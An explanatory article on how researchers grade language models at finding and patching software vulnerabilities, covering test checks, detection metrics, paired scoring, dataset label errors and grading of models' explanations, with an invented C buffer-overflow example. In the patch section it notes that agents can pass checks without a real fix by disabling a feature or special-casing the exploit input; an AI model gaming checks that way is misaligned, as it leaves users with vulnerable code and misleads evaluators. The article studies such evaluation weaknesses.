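# Judging whether language models have found and fixed software vulnerabilities: compilation, tests and reasoning scores

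## Vulnerabilities, patches and the checks used to grade them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker make it do something it should not, such as reveal private data, run the attacker's commands, or stop working. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, now search source code for vulnerabilities and write patches, which are changes to the code meant to remove them. In July 2026, for example, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that tests open-source software for bugs, would attach AI-written patches to some of its reports.

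A patch that looks right can still be wrong, and comparing several models quickly produces hundreds of patches to judge. Most studies therefore grade automatically by compiling the patched program, running its tests, replaying the known attack and counting the successes. The reliability of that count depends on what each check covers.

The standard definition of a vulnerability is a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page from the US standards institute, reproduces this definition from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which keeps a public catalogue of known flaws. Each flaw in the catalogue has a CVE ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) identifier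 stands for a type of weakness, which thousands of CVEs can share. For example, CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a crafted file name lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted directory.

### An invented example

The following invented C function receives a message from the network, copies it into a buffer (a fixed-size block of memory, here 64 bytes) and passes it on.

```c
void receive(const unsigned char *msg)
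{
    unsigned char buf[64];
    size_t n = msg[0] * 256 + msg[1];  /* length stated by the sender */
    memcpy(buf, msg + 2, n);           /* copies n bytes, whatever n is */
    deliver(buf, n);
}
```

The first two bytes of the message give its length, from 0 to 65,535. The program never checks this number against the buffer's size, 64 bytes. If a sender gives a length of 300 and supplies 300 bytes, the last 236 are written past the end of the buffer, over other data that often includes the address where the program will continue after the function ends. An attacker who chooses those bytes well may be able to take over the program. The missing check is the root cause, the faulty logic that makes the vulnerability possible. The 300-byte message is a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC), an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability. Some papers call this a "proof of vulnerability"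 (PoV).

### Detection and repair

Detection means deciding whether a piece of code is vulnerable, and why. A good answer here is "yes, because the sender controls the number of bytes copied and the buffer holds only 64". A model could also answer "yes" but wrongly blame `deliver`. A yes-or-no score counts both answers as correct, so some studies grade the explanation too. The grader can be a person or an LLM judge, a language model asked to grade another model's work. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that model-based graders can handle free-form answers but can vary from run to run, and need calibration against human graders.

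Repair means changing the code so that it is no longer vulnerable and still works. Discovery and repair call for different evidence, and the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, scored them separately. According to *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a team earned credit for discovery by submitting an input that triggered the flaw, and for repair by submitting a patch, which the organisers later validated by hand.

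Studies of repair usually don't ask the model to find the flaw. According to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), the model typically receives the program, some evidence of the flaw (such as a crashing input or a report from a tool that scans code for dangerous patterns) and sometimes tests. Success on such a task doesn't show that the model could have found the flaw unaided.

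The model often works as an agent, meaning it can run commands and edit files. The harness is the software that gives it the task and grades the result. Anthropic calls this the "evaluation harness" to distinguish it from the "agent harness", the software that lets a model use tools.

### What the checks do

The first check is whether the patched code compiles. A compiler turns source code into a program that can run, so patched code that does not compile cannot be tested further. Successful compilation shows that the code is well formed, but it is only weak evidence that the code is safe.

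Regression tests are the tests a project already had before anyone fixed the vulnerability. They check the project's ordinary behaviour, so a patch that breaks a feature may fail them, but only if they cover that feature.

Replaying the PoC shows whether the known attack still works. But a C program that writes past the end of a buffer does not always crash, since it may overwrite something unimportant and keep running. Evaluators therefore often build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory misuse and stops the program. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation describes a widely used sanitizer in which the compiler inserts extra checks, and the program prints a report and exits with an error code at the first out-of-bounds access.

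When a PoC attack fails, the patch may have blocked it, or the program may never have started. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies each PoC run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. It counts timeouts and build failures as inconclusive so that a broken test setup isn't mistaken for a successful repair.

Some checks test a patch against new attack inputs as well as the known exploit. One source of these inputs is fuzzing, running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), a collection of repair tasks built from flaws found by fuzzing, fuzzes each patched program again. Iranmanesh and colleagues instead have an AI agent study the patched program and try to write an exploit that gets past the patch.

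Maintainers' tests are those that a project's developers added with their own fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses them to check whether a patch behaves as the developers intended on inputs close to the bug, which can include legitimate inputs that the older tests never covered. A maintainers' test can also serve as the PoC check. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of Python repair tasks, uses the security test shipped with each official fix as its exploit check, alongside the project's other tests.

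Working products use much the same checks. Google checks that each OSS-Fuzz patch compiles, resolves the crash and passes the functionality tests, and its engineers also review the patches during the trial phase. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*, the manual for its Codex Security tool, also calls for checks for nearby bypasses and leaves closing the finding to the user.

### Five patches for one flaw

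Suppose five models each submit a patch for the invented function. Patch A changes nothing. Patch B deletes the function's body, so no message gets through. Patch C rejects only a stated length of 300. Patch D rejects any length above 64. Patch E rejects any length of 64 or more, so it refuses a legitimate message that exactly fills the buffer.

| Patch | Compilation | Regression tests | PoC (length 300) | New attack inputs | Maintainers' tests |
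|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no change | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| B: body deleted | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| C: rejects only 300 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| D: rejects above 64 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| E: rejects 64 and above | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |

In the two attack columns, "pass" means that the attack no longer works.

These results rest on assumptions:

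- The rules of the protocol allow messages of up to 64 bytes and require the program to drop longer ones.
- The calling code has already confirmed that as many bytes arrived as the sender stated. Without this there would be a second flaw, which patch D would leave open: a sender could state 60, send 5, and have the function pass on 55 bytes of whatever lay next in memory.
- Compiler warnings do not stop the build.
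- The regression tests send messages of 5 and 40 bytes through the function and check what arrives. They never send exactly 64 bytes, or more.
- The new attack inputs have lengths 65, 299 and 5,000. They and the PoC run on a build with AddressSanitizer.
- The maintainers added two tests with their fix. A 64-byte message must arrive intact, and a 65-byte message must be dropped.

The same patches would get different grades under different assumptions. If the regression tests never called `receive`, patch B would fail only the maintainers' tests. If the regression tests included a 64-byte message, patch E would fail them. Without the sanitizer, a 65-byte message might overrun the buffer by one byte with no visible effect, and an evaluator could record the attack as blocked when it had succeeded.

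Patch C is a symptom patch, which stops the observed failure but leaves the root cause in place. Le and colleagues list the techniques used in B and C, disabling the feature and special-casing the PoC input, among the ways an agent can satisfy a check without a real fix. The example is simpler than much real code because the missing comparison belongs beside the line that fails. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a flaw in the Ruby implementation mruby where the crash occurs in one component and the faulty logic is in another.

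### The two conditions for a correct repair

A correct repair must remove the flaw for every input and preserve the program's intended behaviour. Patches A and C fail the first condition, B and E fail the second, and only D meets both. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, also requires that a fix introduce no new vulnerabilities. This requirement falls under the second condition, since a new flaw is not intended behaviour, but it is easy to forget when the tests cover only the old flaw.

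The maintainers normally decide what the intended behaviour is. The definition that NIST reproduces even allows for removing an affected feature altogether. Patch B would be a proper repair if the maintainers had decided to stop accepting these messages, but in the example they had not.

Researchers call a patch "plausible" when it passes the available checks. They reserve "correct" for patches that meet a stricter standard, but disagree about what that standard should be. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025) requires a correct patch to behave the same as the developers' own fix. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, judge correctness by what the software is supposed to do, so a correct patch may differ from the developers' fix. Their definition fits the two conditions better because developers' fixes can be incomplete and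 can include incidental choices that aren't required.

### Why tests can refute a repair but not prove it

The first condition must hold for every input, and the second for everything the program is supposed to do, so one counterexample is enough to refute either. A length of 299 gets past patch C, so C is not a repair, however many other tests it passes. A 64-byte message shows that E is not a repair either.

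Passing is much weaker evidence. Of the 65,536 lengths that a sender can state, 65,471 are too long for the buffer. The PoC tries one of them and the new attack inputs try three more, which leaves 65,467 untried. Adding tests shrinks that number, but if the list of attack inputs omits even one dangerous length, a patch could reject only the listed lengths, pass every attack on the list and still leave the program vulnerable. *PoCo* (2025), a paper on generating exploits, notes that a correct patch must block every exploitable path, while an exploit needs only one. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that when their own attacking agent finds no way past a patch, they know only that this particular search failed.

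The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception. If a function has a finite set of possible inputs, an evaluator can try them all. A computer could run all 65,536 lengths quickly, but the message's contents can also vary. A 64-byte message alone can have 256<sup>64</sup> different contents, a number with about 155 digits. An evaluator can ignore the contents only after reading the code and seeing that they don't affect the copying.

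Edsger Dijkstra reached a similar conclusion in *Structured programming*, arguing that a proof of correctness should depend on the program's text because there are far too many inputs to sample. The proof for patch D is short. After the new check, *n* is at most 64, so the copy puts at most 64 bytes into a 64-byte buffer. For those lengths, the remaining lines are the same as before, so the patched program treats every legitimate message as the original did. Few real patches can be proved correct so briefly. Evaluators also can't always compare a patch with a trusted fix instead, because deciding whether two programs behave identically is, as Meta notes, an undecidable problem, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every pair of programs.

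Even a failed test shows that a patch is wrong only if the test itself is sound. According to Wu and colleagues, the value of any test result depends on which behaviours the tests cover, whether the expected results are right, and the environment in which the tests run. Suppose the maintainers' fix had also written the word "oversize" to a log, and their test looked for that word. Patch D would then fail, although it meets both conditions. This would be a false rejection, where a check fails a good patch. A false acceptance is the opposite error, where a check passes a bad patch, as the PoC check does with patch C.

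## Scoring a model's verdict that code is vulnerable

The simplest test of detection gives a model functions whose status is already known and asks whether each one is vulnerable. Flagging a vulnerable function is a true positive, and flagging a sound one is a false positive, or false alarm. Clearing a sound function is a true negative, and clearing a vulnerable one is a false negative, or miss. Researchers turn the four counts (TP, FP, TN and FN) into rates:

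- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share of sound functions that it flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right, TP / (TP + FP).
- Accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are right.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

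Accuracy is misleading when most code is sound. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C and C++ functions. A program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be right about 97% of the time on this dataset without finding any vulnerabilities.

F1 has the opposite weakness. It can be too high for a model that flags too much if the test contains too little sound code. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on vulnerable functions only, so false alarms were impossible and precision was always 1.0. Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of at least 0.978 on the C functions, but a program that flagged every function would have scored 1.0.

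### How rarity lowers precision

Precision also depends on how common vulnerabilities are in the code under review. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and 100 of the 10,000 functions it checks are vulnerable. It flags 90 of the vulnerable functions and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are correct, a precision of about 8%. On a test set that is half vulnerable, the same detector would have a precision of 90%.

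In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and a share *v* of vulnerable functions,

precision = *rv* / (*rv* + *f*(1 − *v*)).

The detector in the example would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to about 0.9%, without losing any recall, for half of its alarms to be right. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) used medical testing to make the same point, that a test for something very rare must be extremely accurate or almost every positive result will be false.

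Ding and colleagues built this into a metric. They tune a detector until its false positive rate falls below a fixed limit, such as 0.5%, and report the share of vulnerabilities it misses. In the example above, a detector with 90% recall at that limit would be right in nearly two thirds of its alarms. The method needs a detector that outputs a graded score, so it doesn't work for a chatbot that answers only yes or no.

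### Paired scoring

PrimeVul also includes a harder test that pairs vulnerable functions with their fixed versions. The model judges the two versions separately and earns credit only if it flags the vulnerable one and clears the fixed one.

The two versions usually share most of their text, including the function names and the risky calls. Patch D in the invented example adds one comparison before the `memcpy` line. A model that flags any `memcpy` with a length from the network will flag both versions and get the pair wrong. To get the pair right, it has to account for the new comparison, which makes the copy safe.

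Given a pair of code versions, one vulnerable and one not, a model can get both right, flag both, clear both, or get both wrong by reversing them. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) compared these outcomes with F1 scores computed from the same answers. On 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of seven commercial and large open models, 0.67, but it got only 11% of the pairs right and flagged both versions in 82%. A program that flags everything in a half-vulnerable test set would also score 0.67, since its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. Across six benchmarks, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which both versions were flagged, but only 0.16 with the share of correct pairs.

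Tossing a coin for each function gets 25% of pairs right, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, but it also reverses 25%, flagging only the fixed version. A program that flags each function at random with probability *p* gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and reverses the same share. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones to get a "net score", which is zero on average for any such program. The net score equals recall minus the false positive rate on the paired functions, because pairs with both versions flagged add equally to the two rates and cancel out. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

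However, in 64 of the 68 cases, the models gave both versions of a function the same answer more often than independent guesses would. This is expected if the models based their verdicts mostly on the text that the versions share.

### Wrong labels and duplicates

All of these scores depend on correct labels. Most large datasets come from fix commits, which are recorded sets of changes that repaired a known vulnerability. The usual method takes every function the commit changed and labels its earlier version vulnerable. But developers often make other changes in the same commit, such as adjusting spacing or updating the code that calls the repaired function, so the method also labels functions vulnerable when they contain only these other changes.

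Big-Vul, a widely used dataset, was built with this method. The survey *Direction for Detection* (2024) lists two manual reviews of Big-Vul samples, which found 45% and 61% of the labels wrong. Ding and colleagues cite a third, which found only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels correct. The results probably differ partly because the reviewers used different standards. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, who reported the 45% figure in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023), checked only whether the code was relevant to the reported vulnerability. The reviewers behind the 25% figure checked whether the function itself was vulnerable.

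Duplicates also inflate scores, because a model trained on one copy of a function can recognise the other in the test set. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul's test set also appeared in its training set. When Croft and colleagues removed duplicates from the datasets they studied, performance fell by as much as 82%.

PrimeVul removed exact copies, used stricter labelling rules and tested models on later code than they had trained on. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 68.26% on Big-Vul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. Bad labels and duplicates don't explain the whole drop, because vulnerable functions are also about half as common in PrimeVul, which lowers precision on its own. Even allowing for that, very little of the model's apparent skill carried over to PrimeVul.

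PrimeVul also has labelling errors. Manual checks found 86% of the labels correct under one of its labelling rules and 92% under the other. If the version labelled vulnerable never was, a model that correctly judges both versions safe is marked wrong on the pair.

The "safe" label on a fixed version means only that one known flaw is gone. In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) built a paired test from 100 Python vulnerabilities. They acknowledge that they count a false alarm when a model flags a fixed function for some other flaw.

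### What 2026 models score on pairs

In 2024, GPT-4 got 12.9% of PrimeVul's pairs right. The seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested in 2026 were given only the function and got between 6% and 25% right, depending on the model and benchmark.

Adding information to the prompt has had mixed results. VulTriage, which adds descriptions of weakness types and of how data moves through the function, had a published score of 33.8% of pairs right with GPT-4o. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) could not reproduce that figure when they ran VulTriage's released code with three newer open models. It got 14% to 26% of the pairs right.

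Letting a model search the whole repository helped more. Sun and Meng had one model form hypotheses about the flaw while a smaller one looked up evidence in the project's files. Across three models, the share of correct pairs rose from 19–26% to 30–42%. In one of their cases, a function called `publish` checks that the user may publish, but not that the user may publish this particular draft. The default policy, in another file, lets anyone pass the check. The code looks protected when the function is read alone, so some of the low scores on isolated functions occur because the model had too little information to answer.

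In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) also gave their agents the repository. One agent lists suspicious statements, and another tries to confirm or rule out each one. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system got 42% of 200 PrimeVul pairs right.

| System | Test | Pairs right | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, function only | 1,000 C/C++ pairs | 11% | 93% | 84% |
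| Claude Opus 4.8, function only | same 1,000 pairs | 18% | 71% | 55% |
| Grok 4.3, function only | same 1,000 pairs | 25% | 78% | 57% |
| VulTriage with GLM-5.3-Flash | 435 PrimeVul pairs | 26% | 64% | 46% |
| DREA with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 Python pairs | 42% | 80% | 45% |
| SBVUL with Claude Opus 5.5 | 200 PrimeVul pairs | 42% | 94% | 54% |

The tests differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. A system called Phoenix scored higher, at 64.4%, but its result doesn't belong in the comparison. As Pinzger and colleagues point out, Phoenix derives its description of safe behaviour from both versions of the function and the text of the fix, so its input already contains the answer.

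Opus 5.5 missed only 13 of the 200 vulnerable versions, but it also flagged 54% of the fixed versions, which accounts for nearly all the pairs it lost. Pinzger and colleagues calculate that if 3% of a project's functions were vulnerable, these rates would give a precision of about 5%, meaning that about one in 20 flagged functions would be vulnerable. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because the false positive rate was measured on fixed versions of vulnerable functions, and most functions look less suspicious than those.

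Some of the alarms may also have been right. Under a different rule, Pinzger and colleagues count an alarm on a fixed version as an error only if it points to the flaw that the fix removed, and they credit an alarm on a vulnerable version only if its explanation is correct. Opus 5.5 then gets 75.5% of the pairs right. The gap between 42% and 75.5% comes mostly from alarms about other supposed flaws in the fixed code, and no one has established how many of those flaws are real.

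### The Deception Benchmark

In September 2026, Amazon Web Services released the Deception Benchmark, a test built around false alarms, with a blog post titled *The state of AI for security*. The benchmark has 14,822 code samples in 16 languages, of which 9,695 count towards the score. About half are vulnerable, and the rest look risky but are safe. In one example, a web page passes a visitor's input to a database, which suggests SQL injection (smuggling database commands into the input), but the query is written so that the database treats the input only as data. In 2,707 of the scored samples, whether the code is vulnerable depends on how it is deployed, for instance on whether a network rule blocks the route an attacker would need.

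AWS tested 12 models with a direct question and with a "proof-of-exploit" prompt, which, as the name suggests, puts the burden on showing that an attack would work. The results for five of them were:

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Vulnerabilities missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof-of-exploit | Vulnerabilities missed, proof-of-exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
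| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |

AWS proposes that models used in production should at least keep both error rates below 10%. No model did so under either prompt. The stricter prompt made every model raise fewer false alarms but miss more real vulnerabilities.

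These rates don't predict how often a model will raise false alarms on ordinary code, because AWS tried the samples on leading models while building the benchmark and discarded any that a model easily got right. The models in AWS's test also had to answer in a single turn, without tools. On a different test set, *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false positive rates of 15% to 46% for general-purpose models. The paper argues for specialised security models, and the specialised model in its comparison had the lowest rate, 9.7%.

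The labels seem better than those mined from commits. Several reviewers checked each one independently, and AWS moved disputed samples out of the scored set instead of relabelling them. A human check of 100 random scored samples found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

### CWE-bench: finding and repairing together

A model that flags everything does well on recall, but it can't repair a flaw without locating it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) therefore score detection through repair in *CWE-bench*. Each of their 250 tasks starts from a real open-source repository into which they inserted new vulnerabilities. The tasks cover 185 weakness types and eight programming languages.

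The agent receives the repository and a description of the system and its threat model, meaning who might attack it and how. It isn't told the type of weakness, its location or how many places it affects. It has an hour, with no internet access, to find the flaw and patch it. An attempt succeeds only if the exploits for the inserted flaw fail and the functionality tests still pass.

Eleven agents made four attempts at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1% of its attempts, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder were all within three points of it. GLM 5.3 came last with 42.0%. Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks in at least one of its four attempts, and only 20 of the 250 tasks were never solved by any agent. Cost varied far more than success. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% of its attempts at about $0.04 each, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5.

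Opus 5.5 looks much stronger on CWE-bench than on PrimeVul's pairs, but CWE-bench doesn't penalize false alarms. Every repository contains a flaw, so an agent never has to conclude that the code is sound. It can also patch ten harmless places along with the vulnerable one and still pass, provided the functionality tests succeed. When an attempt fails, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the agent overlooked the flaw or found it and repaired it badly.

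## Grading the explanation behind the verdict

A model can correctly judge that code is vulnerable but give the wrong reason. The verdict has only two possible values, and a function that handles risky data often has several lines a model could blame. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function, `get_conn_text`, in which a `strncpy` call can read past the end of a block of memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged the function but blamed a later `sprintf` call and described the faulty `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who acted on this answer would probably have rewritten the `sprintf` line and left the vulnerability in place.

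Sun and Meng use the term "lucky hit" for a case where a model correctly judges code to be vulnerable but gives a wrong explanation. Counting lucky hits requires a reference account of the real flaw, which usually comes from the CVE description and the developers' fix. A grader then decides whether the model's explanation describes the same flaw.

Ullah, Han and colleagues made an early attempt to automate the grading of explanations in *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?* (December 2023). Their framework, SecLLMHolmes, tested eight models on 228 code scenarios. It compared each model's explanation with a reference explanation using ROUGE (which counts shared words and phrases), cosine similarity (which compares numerical representations of the two texts) and GPT-4's judgement. The models often gave incorrect reasons even when they correctly identified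 a vulnerability.

ROUGE and cosine similarity measure resemblance, which is a poor guide to correctness. "The code checks the length before copying" and "the code never checks the length before copying" differ by one word, but only the second describes a vulnerability. Most of the later studies discussed here use an LLM judge instead.

### Ground truth, prediction and root cause

Lu and colleagues describe each result with a triplet (*G*, *P*, *R*). *G* is the ground truth, 1 for vulnerable code and 0 for fixed code. *P* is the model's prediction, coded the same way. *R* records whether the model's stated root cause matches the documented one. The last column below applies their categories to the invented function from the first section, with patch D as the fixed version.

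| Code (*G*) | Verdict (*P*) | Stated cause (*R*) | Counts as | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (1) | Vulnerable (1) | Match | True positive | "*n* can exceed 64" |
| Vulnerable (1) | Vulnerable (1) | Mismatch | False negative | "`deliver` is unsafe" |
| Vulnerable (1) | Safe (0) | Not used | False negative | "No flaw" |
| Fixed (0) | Safe (0) | Not used | True negative | "No flaw" |
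| Fixed (0) | Vulnerable (1) | Mismatch | False positive | "*n* can still exceed 64" |
| Fixed (0) | Vulnerable (1) | Match | True negative | "*n* now has a limit, but `deliver` is unsafe" |

As under the alternative rule that Pinzger and colleagues applied to SBVUL, flagging vulnerable code for the wrong reason counts as a miss, but flagging fixed code does not count against the model if the explanation leaves out the repaired flaw or recognises the fix. Lu and colleagues then use the adjusted counts to calculate "reasoning" precision, recall and F1 with the usual formulas.

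The test set has 114 CVEs, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. GPT-5 drafted the reference explanations from CVE descriptions, fixes and developers' discussions. For 100 of the CVEs, two of the researchers worked out the root cause without seeing GPT-5's explanation, and their conclusions matched it every time. The other 14 had conflicting evidence, which the researchers resolved by hand.

Ten models judged every sample under two prompts. The basic prompt contained the code and its surrounding context. The other also named a CWE type and asked whether the code had a flaw of that type. GPT-5 then graded all 4,560 explanations. It had to reject any that blamed the wrong variable, function or check, left out an essential causal link, or were generic.

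Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a mismatched reason. The share was 34.6% under the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the weakness type. For Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, F1 was around 60–65% for detection but about 29–50% for reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B did far worse. Under the basic prompt, it flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct flags lacked the right cause.

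The 30.3% figure covers correct verdicts on both vulnerable and fixed code, so it is not a rate of lucky hits. (The basic prompt produced 1,172 correct verdicts, but the ten models gave only 1,140 answers on vulnerable code, so some of the correct verdicts must have been on fixed code.) The figure averages ten models, some as weak as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B, and none of them is recent by the standards of late 2026. In a separate exploratory run, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which could look things up in the repository, reached reasoning F1 scores of 78.5% and 81.4%.

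Lu and colleagues also read 400 explanations, identified 12 types of failure, and had GPT-5 sort all the failures into those types. Two common types were ignoring evidence against the conclusion, such as a check already in the code, and misreading the logic within a single function. Inventing variables or function calls was less common. Most bad explanations therefore refer to real code, so a reader can't dismiss them at a glance.

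### The Lucky Hit Rate

Sun and Meng, whose two-agent system DREA appeared in the previous section, grade explanations only when a model has correctly flagged vulnerable code. Their judge, GPT-4.1, receives the CVE description, the message and code changes of the fix, the CWE labels and the model's final analysis. It checks whether the analysis has the right type of weakness, the right code elements, the right root cause and a consistent account of how an attack would work. The score is

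Lucky Hit Rate = (correct flags with inaccurate reasoning) / (all correct flags).

They graded three models on 100 Python vulnerabilities, first with only the function in view and then with DREA searching the repository:

| Model | Setting | Vulnerabilities flagged | Flagged with the right reason | Lucky Hit Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DREA | 80 | 36 | 55% |
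| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | DREA | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | DREA | 53 | 36 | 32% |

With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 27 more vulnerabilities than GPT-5.2, but each model explained 36 correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2's large advantage in recall therefore disappears when a detection counts only if its explanation is correct.

The Lucky Hit Rate can also mislead when read alone. With DREA, all three models explained more vulnerabilities correctly, but two of them had a higher, and therefore worse, rate. Sun and Meng suggest that the additional vulnerabilities were harder to explain. A very cautious model could get a rate of zero by flagging one obvious flaw and explaining it correctly. The share of all vulnerabilities that a model both flags and explains correctly is a fairer summary, and it equals recall × (1 − Lucky Hit Rate).

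When the models reasoned incorrectly, they often blamed "insufficient input validation", whatever the actual flaw. That description loosely fits many vulnerabilities, including the one in the invented function, so a lenient grader could easily accept it.

Under paired scoring, a model can still get a pair right by luck if it flags the vulnerable version for a bad reason and clears the fixed version.

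### Plausible flaws that the CVE does not document

Suppose a model flags the original invented function because a sender might supply fewer bytes than stated. The calling code rules this out, but this can't be determined from the function alone, and the same finding would be correct in another program. But the reference describes only the overflow of the 64-byte buffer.

Sun and Meng count such an answer as inaccurate, just as they count it as a false alarm on the fixed version.

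Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, a study of how to train models for vulnerability detection, treat the two versions differently. Their judge chooses one of three grades for each explanation:

| Grade | On vulnerable code | On fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | "Correct": flags the code and gives the documented root cause | "Correct": reports no vulnerabilities |
| Middle grade | "Partially incorrect": flags the code but gives another root cause | "Unknown": reports only flaws with other root causes |
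| No credit | "Incorrect": calls the code safe | "Incorrect": reports the flaw that the fix removed |

Answers given the middle grade, "unknown", get no credit on vulnerable code but full credit on fixed code. Li and colleagues accept "unknown" on fixed code because their data show only that one particular flaw is gone. The judge must choose "unknown" even if the model reports the same kind of flaw in a different place.

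A good argument for the strict rule on vulnerable code is that the documented flaw is the only one someone has confirmed. Without the rule, a model could earn credit for any plausible-sounding suspicion. But the rule also penalises a model that finds a second, real vulnerability that nobody has reported, because its answer counts as a lucky hit. Published rates of lucky hits therefore include an unknown number of explanations that were right about some other flaw.

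The lenient rule for fixed code creates the opposite problem, especially because Li and colleagues also let a model list extra flaws beside the documented one. A model could list ten suspected flaws in the vulnerable version, including the documented one, and then list only the other nine in the fixed version. It would be graded correct on both versions, even if all nine were imaginary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives an upper bound on precision. A more accurate estimate would require checking each extra claim with an exploit or an expert review, which takes a lot of work.

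### Explanations graded by people

The highest scores in this literature come from a human grader. Lira and colleagues tested four models on vulnerable functions only and had one practitioner rate the explanations for 251 of those functions. Excluding responses without a structured explanation left 986 responses.

The practitioner gave each explanation two scores from 0 to 2. For correctness, a 2 required the right type of vulnerability, the right location and the right root cause. A 1 meant the right type with a wrong location or an incomplete cause, and a 0 meant the wrong type or a fundamentally incorrect explanation. The second score, comprehensiveness, also covered whether the explanation described a way to exploit or repair the flaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.94 over the two scales and got full marks on both for 93.6% of its explanations. Even the lowest average, GPT-4.1 Mini's, was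 1.84.

*VADER* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also used human graders but reported much lower scores. Its dataset contains 174 vulnerabilities from open-source projects. For each one, a security expert wrote an explanation, a fix and a test plan, and a second expert reviewed them. The model has to identify the flaw, give its CWE type and severity, explain it, patch it and describe how to test the patch.

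In VADER, at least two experts score each response without knowing which model wrote it. They award up to 5 points for the patch, 2 for the explanation and 3 for the classification and test plan. Finding the flaw earns no separate points, but a model that picks the wrong flaw can lose points in every category.

The six models, all from early 2025 or before, earned between 50% (GPT-4.5) and 56% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of the points for explanation. Few explanations earned partial credit. The median explanation got full marks for five of the six models, and at least a quarter of every model's explanations got zero.

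The paper's text gives Grok 3 Beta an overall score of about 44%, but its results table and the public leaderboard, AfterQuery's *VADER* page, both give 52%. OpenAI's o3 came first in every version of the scores, with about 55%.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Explanations graded | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Correct verdicts on vulnerable and fixed code, ten models | GPT-5 | 70% had a matching reason |
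| Sun and Meng | Correct flags on vulnerable code, three models | GPT-4.1 | 45–74% were accurate |
| Lira and colleagues | Vulnerable functions, four models | One practitioner | 94% got full marks for correctness |
| Liu and colleagues | Vulnerable code, six models | At least two experts | 50–56% of the points |

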